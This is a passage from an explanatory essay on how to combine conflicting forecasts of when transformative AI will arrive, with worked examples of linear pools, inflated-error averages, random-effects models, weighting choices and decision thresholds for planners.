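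Standard deviations also mean less in forecasting. Casertano and colleagues could check their stated errors against the scatter of more than a hundred measurements, but nobody can check a forecaster's error on the date of TAI this way. The two forecasts in the pooling example, 2028 ± 2 and 2045 ± 5, are 3.2 standard deviations apart, but that figure reflects how narrow the ranges are more than the evidence behind them.

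It is harder to remove a forecaster's judgement from a forecast than to remove one telescope's data from a physics result. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project each adjust their model's output to allow for what they think it misses. If they drop one of the model's inputs, they may adjust differently, or keep an adjustment that was meant to correct for that input. The test then measures the model and the forecaster's judgement together. Forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing the model's result before and after the adjustment, as Halstead did for AC.

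A vote on timeline methods would also be less informative than the astronomers' vote, which drew on decades of calibrating Cepheids and supernovae against one another. Voters would have little comparable evidence and might choose the methods they already use. The proton case shows that even experienced physicists can trust the wrong side. If forecasters do vote, they should publish the losing variants, as Casertano and colleagues did, so that others can use them if the majority proves wrong.

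Most awkwardly, forecasts can change what they predict. The proton stays the same size whatever physicists publish about it, but an early date for TAI may attract investment that brings it closer, or frighten a government into slowing AI down. Suppose a group forecasts TAI by 2030, governments respond by restricting large training runs, and TAI arrives in 2045. The forecast would look badly wrong even if TAI would have arrived by 2030 without the restrictions. Extra investment could likewise make a poorly supported early forecast look right.

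Forecasters can limit this problem by stating their conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, and how they expect people to react. They can also record their own estimates before reading anyone else's. Physicists hide their results from themselves partly because new results tend to land close to a known value, and a published AI date can influence the next forecaster in the same way.

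## What does a reconciled forecast look like, step by step?

People who have to plan for transformative AI need a forecast while the methods still disagree. Suppose a forecaster has three forecasts of its arrival, with medians one, four and twenty years after the end of 2026. The numbers are invented, but they are close to the November dates for SAR from Lifland and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI, and the median for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Those real forecasts are for different events, so assume the forecaster has already converted all three into forecasts of TAI and removed any conditions attached to them.

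Each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical error is therefore a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, in either direction. A logarithmic scale suits waiting times because TAI can't arrive in the past, and because someone who expects it in twenty years will usually be wrong by more years than someone who expects it next year. If the median is m years away, the chance of arrival within t years is:

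F(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Forecast | Median | 10–90% range | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | end of 2027 | July 2027 to November 2028 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Middle | end of 2030 | February 2029 to August 2034 | 8% | 67% | over 99% |
| Late | end of 2046 | July 2037 to December 2064 | under 1% | under 1% | 28% |

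The three ranges don't overlap, so at least two of the forecasts must be overconfident or wrong.

### Repairing and grouping the forecasts

Before choosing weights, the forecaster should correct any input that somebody has since measured. Suppose the late forecast came from a compute model that still used Cotra's growth rate for effective compute, 3.6x a year. At the measured rate of 10.7x, effective compute reaches any given level 1.85 times as fast, so the forecast's median falls from 20 years to 10.8. With equal weights on the three forecasts, the combined chance of TAI by the end of 2041 rises from 76% to 91%, while the chance by the end of 2028 stays at 33%.

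Correcting the faulty forecast is better than keeping it and giving it less weight. Cutting its weight from a third to 12% also gives a 91% chance by 2041, but sharing the removed weight between the other two forecasts raises the chance by 2028 from 33% to 44%. That increase is unjustified, because an outdated growth rate in the late model is no evidence that TAI will arrive within two years.

Cotra's model was worth fixing because much of it was sound. Astral Codex Ten credits the report with predicting the current AI boom and says most of the assumptions critics challenged have held up, though its central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

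A forecaster who changes an input that nobody has measured is revising a judgement, and should label the change that way. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC to mid-2028, part of the change came from lowering his estimate of the time horizon AC requires. Someone else could reasonably have left that estimate unchanged.

The forecaster should also correct errors in forecasts whose dates seem right, and some corrections will make the dates later. In August the AI Futures Project removed an approximation that assumed AI contributed nothing to current progress. The model uses recent data to estimate how much extra effective compute it takes to lengthen AI's time horizons. Leaving out AI's contribution made recent growth in effective compute look slower than it was, so the model underestimated the requirement. Because its simulations of future progress did include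 AI's help, they would have reached AC too soon. Brendan Halstead also pointed out that the model's input data were from the previous December. He had since come to expect more spending on AI, which would make the dates earlier.

After the repairs, the forecaster should group forecasts that share their main inputs and give each group a single weight. Suppose the early date came from four models that all started from METR's estimate, as four of November's six dates for SAR did, and the middle and late dates came from one model each. Weighting all six models equally would count METR's estimate four times and give a 63% chance of TAI by the end of 2028, compared with 33% for three equally weighted groups.

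### Combining and widening

If the medians are still 1, 4 and 20 years after the forecaster has finished these repairs, one way to combine them is to average the dates, as physicists average measurements. On a logarithmic scale, the average is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 20, or 4.3 years, which gives a date of April 2031. The ordinary average is higher, at 8.3 years, because the 20-year forecast dominates it.

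Based on the stated errors, the average has an error of 0.5 ÷ √3 = 0.29. But chi-squared is 18, whereas consistent forecasts would give about 2, so the Birge ratio is √(18 ÷ 2) = 3.0. Multiplying the average's error by this ratio increases it to 0.87.

The forecaster can also use an equal linear pool, which gives quite different results:

| Combination | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2041 |
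|---|---|---|---|
| Equal linear pool | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Average with inflated error | 19% | 57% | 92.5% |
| Random-effects prediction | 32% | 54% | 77% |
| Linear pool, weights of 50, 30 and 20% | 48% | 70% | 86% |
| Linear pool, weights of 20, 30 and 50% | 21% | 40% | 64% |

The average with inflated error matches the pool for 2031 but gives much less probability to very early and very late dates. It gives a 7.5% chance of arrival after 2041, compared with the pool's 24%. Its 10–90% range is June 2028 to January 2040, which excludes the medians of the early and late forecasts. Someone who triples the error to be cautious is therefore still treating two of the three forecasts as unlikely.

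The inflated error is misleading here because it measures how precisely we know the centre of the forecasts. If a hundred independent forecasts had landed on each of the three dates, the forecaster would know the centre very precisely, and the 10–90% range would narrow to less than a year (late 2030 to autumn 2031). Yet a third of the forecasts would still have a median in 2027, and another third in 2046.

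Physicists want the centre of the measurements of the gravitational constant because the laboratories' mistakes probably scatter around the true value. A forecaster would need a reason to think the methods' errors scatter around the true arrival date in the same way, and such a reason is hard to find if the methods rest on rival assumptions. If AI can soon automate its own research, the early forecast may be about right, and the other two are too late.

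The random-effects model offers a better way to use the same average. Its formula gives a between-method deviation, τ, of 1.41. The forecaster then treats the arrival date as one more draw from the scatter that produced the three forecasts, so its error includes both that scatter and the uncertainty about the centre:

√(1.41² + 0.87²) = 1.66

This gives 32%, 54% and 77%, almost the same as the linear pool. Unlike the pool, the random-effects prediction is a smooth curve that allows any date, including those between the forecasts. Since the two methods nearly agree, the wide tails come mainly from the size of the disagreement between the forecasts and depend little on the formula.

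Three forecasts are too few to estimate τ well. A t-distribution with two degrees of freedom allows for this with its heavier tails and gives 34%, 53% and 73%.

Each method's own stated error matters much less, because about 86% of the pool's variance comes from the distance between the forecasts. Raising the error from 0.5 to 0.8 gives the pool 33%, 54% and 77%. The pool also makes no allowance for all three forecasts being wrong. Reserving 10% of the weight for that, as Cotra did, and assigning it to arrival after 2041 or never lowers the pool to 30%, 50% and 68%.

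### Varying the weights and reporting the result

Equal weights are also a choice, so the forecaster should try several sets of weights. Giving the early, middle and late forecasts weights of 50%, 30% and 20% produces combined probabilities of 48%, 70% and 86%. Reversing the weights lowers these to 21%, 40% and 64% and moves the median from early 2029 to spring 2035.

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the late forecast to the early one adds nine points to the chance of arrival by 2028, ten by 2031 and seven by 2041. Readers who disagree with the weights can use these figures to adjust the result without redoing the calculation.

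A short report of the result could be:

> TAI has about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 56% chance by the end of 2031 and a 76% chance by the end of 2041. Reasonable changes to the weights on the methods shift these probabilities to 21–48%, 40–70% and 64–86%, respectively. The methods' median arrival dates differ widely, falling at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2046.

The forecaster should also list the repairs, the groups, the date of the latest evidence and any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. It is best to leave out the 4.3-year average, because readers would remember "2031" even though the pool gives only about an 18% chance that TAI will arrive in 2030–2032.

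### Averaging, discarding, adjusting or keeping the views apart

Forecasters disagree about whether to do any of this. Cotra weighted the biological anchors by judgement, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters each weight time horizons, coding uplift and revenue the same way.

Such weights can vary widely among colleagues. Eight Epoch AI staff rated how likely each published model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Their weights for biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83% and averaged 50%. Applying the two extreme sets of weights to the models' own probabilities gives about a 16% chance of TAI by 2050 for one colleague and about 41% for the other. The published average was 27%.

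Epoch AI combined these models with a linear pool because each starts from different assumptions. It averaged the log odds of the judgement-based forecasts because those forecasters had already taken all their evidence into account.

Averaging the methods' forecasts, with weights set by judgment, suits someone who needs a single probability and thinks each method has a real chance of being right. The weights are opinions, but they are visible and other people can change them.

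#### Discarding a method

Eliezer Yudkowsky would not give the biological anchors any weight. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He objects to the method itself, so he would distrust the anchors even if they gave a date he agreed with.

If he is right, averaging the anchors doesn't help. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the truth, but the average of estimates unrelated to the truth is also unrelated to it. Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, but that would then be no evidence that the middle ones are accurate.

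Discarding a forecast has a larger effect than any of the changes to the weights above. Without the late forecast, the equal pool gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2028, 84% by 2031 and over 99% by 2041. Without the early forecast, it gives 4%, 34% and 64% by the same years. Giving the late forecast a 5% weight instead of discarding it raises the chance of arrival after 2041 from 0.2% to 3.8%. A forecast with zero weight also cannot regain weight from later evidence.

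Discarding a method therefore makes sense when its result would carry no information even with perfect inputs. One test is whether a very different date from the method would have changed the forecaster's mind about discarding it. Yudkowsky can pass this test, but someone who cites the anchors when they give 2030 and dismisses them when they give 2052 can't. Disliking one input is a weaker objection, and it calls for repairing the method instead.

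#### Adjusting a model by hand

The AI Futures Project also adjusts its model's output. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Halstead had reasons for both an earlier and a later date. Early tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, which favoured an earlier date. But AI's trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck, and there could be problems nobody had thought of.

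An adjustment like this is an average with an unnamed alternative. Lowering 70% to 60% is the same as giving the model 80% of the weight and the rest to a forecast with a 20% chance by 2030. Seeing this helps the forecaster ask what that alternative is and whether it deserves a fifth of the weight.

Small adjustments to probabilities can also move the late dates a long way. Lifland and colleagues published each author's range in August:

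| Author | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The ranges begin within six months of one another but end forty years apart. Kokotajlo moved the model's result earlier by only a month, while Halstead's ten-point cut moved the 90% date from about 2035 to 2050.

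Such adjustments have a mixed record. For *AI 2027*, Lifland's model had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He published 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and last August still thought 2030 looked more accurate. That month he also moved the new model's forecast later, by a smaller amount, and worried that a shortage of training data might slow progress. By November, METR's estimate had convinced the whole group that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, so the August adjustment had probably made his forecast worse. An allowance for unknown errors should usually add probability to early dates as well as late ones.

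Hand adjustment suits a model that captures most of what matters but omits something the forecaster can name. The adjustment is easier to check when it is built into the simulation. Halstead did this for the time between AC and TED-AI, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips. Each simulation capped that time at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A quarter of the simulations also set a minimum of six months, to allow for steps that nobody can rush. Anyone who thinks a two-year cap is too short can change it and rerun the model.

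#### Keeping the views apart

Sarma and colleagues at RAND would rather not average the forecasts. They recommend that planners look at the theory of technological change behind each forecast and test their plans against all of the theories. They group experts into four positions:

| Position | Expected date | Main implication |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up current methods is enough | late 2020s to early 2030s | urgent investment in safety |
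| Current methods need new ideas | mid-2030s to 2040s | build capacity steadily and watch for progress |
| Current methods face fundamental limits | 2050s or later | regulate narrow AI and fund other approaches |
| Capabilities may come soon, but the economy will change slowly | economic transformation in the 2040s or later | respond to effects on jobs as they appear |

Averaging these dates would be especially misleading because the fourth position is compatible with any of the other three.

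RAND draws a comparison with defence planning. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have severe consequences, and takes a long time to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues also cite wargames held in 2024, in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An average date would have hidden the assumptions that produced those differences.

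The main weakness of separate scenarios is that an agency still has to decide how much of its budget goes to each. If it prepares equally for an early and a late arrival, it has in effect given each half the weight, whether or not it calls that a forecast. Without probabilities, people also have no way to object that one scenario is getting too much money.

Keeping the views apart suits an organisation that can prepare for several outcomes at once, or a group of people who will never agree on weights. It can also be a good first step for a forecaster who intends to average them. The scenarios show which facts would make each view more likely, such as whether larger training runs keep producing AI that can handle unfamiliar problems.

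### When a decision depends on the split

For some decisions, the pooled probability is the only part of the forecast that matters. Someone offered a bet on TAI arriving by the end of 2031 can calculate the expected winnings from the pooled 56% and the odds. The expected winnings are the same whether every method gives 56% or one gives 99% and another gives almost zero.

The disagreement matters more when different actions are useful at different times. Suppose a funder can afford one of three safety programmes, which would be equally valuable if they worked. A crash programme helps only if TAI arrives by the end of 2028. A medium programme takes three years to set up and is out of date after six. A training programme for researchers takes ten years. The table shows the chance that TAI arrives while each programme is useful.

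| Programme | Useful if TAI arrives | Equal linear pool | Average with inflated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | by the end of 2028 | 33% | 19% |
| Medium | in 2030–32 | 18% | 31% |
| Training | after 2036 | 32% | 17% |

A funder who relied on the average with inflated error would choose the medium programme, which has the best chance under that forecast. Under the pooled forecast it has the worst chance, even if the weights are changed to 50, 30 and 20% or to 20, 30 and 50%. The average date falls in a period that is likely only under the middle forecast.

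#### Finding the weight that changes the decision

A forecaster who can't settle the weights can work out which weight would change the decision. Suppose some precaution would prevent a large loss if TAI arrives by the end of 2028, and would be wasted otherwise. It is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the loss, is below the probability of arrival by then. With a weight w on the early forecast and the rest split equally between the other two, that probability is:

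0.917w + 0.083 × (1 − w) ÷ 2

If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking whenever w is above about 7%. Most people in the debate could agree to it, including many who think the early forecast is probably wrong. If the precaution costs 40% of the loss, w must be above 41%, so the decision depends on the weights they disagree about.

This calculation also helps with an argument that Sarma and colleagues find unresolved. Some people say that governments should plan for early arrival because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Evaluation tools, technical staff and monitoring would be useful even if TAI didn't arrive until 2050. Critics reply that almost any precaution can be defended by pointing to a catastrophe, and that the costs of acting too soon are easy to overlook, partly because nobody can count the research projects that never started. Rules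 written too early may also favour large companies that can afford to comply with them, or block AI tools that would help defenders. Stating the cost as a share of the loss requires each side to give a number, though it doesn't settle the argument.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies in a similar way. They would start work now on anything that is useful whenever TAI arrives, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, and have governments say openly which other policies depend on a particular date. For those policies, the right moment to act varies:

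- **Security measures** should respond to what AI can do in tests, before anyone releases it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- **Research funding and infrastructure** should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting them is expensive.
- **Help for displaced workers** can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments need years to legislate for it and set it up.

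If setting up the programmes takes five years, the pooled forecast gives a 56% chance that TAI will arrive before they are ready. RAND acknowledges that many of its recommended preparations would come too late under the earliest forecasts.

#### Waiting for evidence

Waiting two years is also more informative when the uncertainty comes from a few confident methods that contradict one another. Suppose TAI has not arrived by the end of 2028. The early forecast had put 92% on arrival by then, so its weight in the equal pool falls from 33% to 4%, and the pool's chance of TAI by the end of 2031 falls from 56% to 34%. If the starting forecast were instead the average with inflated error, the same news would lower that chance only from 57% to 47%.

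A decision-maker who can delay an expensive commitment therefore has good reason to, provided acting in 2029 would still be soon enough. But the pool gives a one-in-three chance that TAI arrives before the end of 2028, in which case the delay will have been a mistake.

It is safer to choose earlier signs that would prompt a review of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners rethink the assumptions behind late arrival dates: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. If the 50% time horizon is one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks in about March 2027.

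They warn against letting such signs trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top scores on tests designed to last for years, and governments didn't change course dramatically after any one of those events. It is hard to say in advance what a milestone will mean. Planners can still agree beforehand to revisit their weights when one is reached, and write down how far they expect the weights to move.
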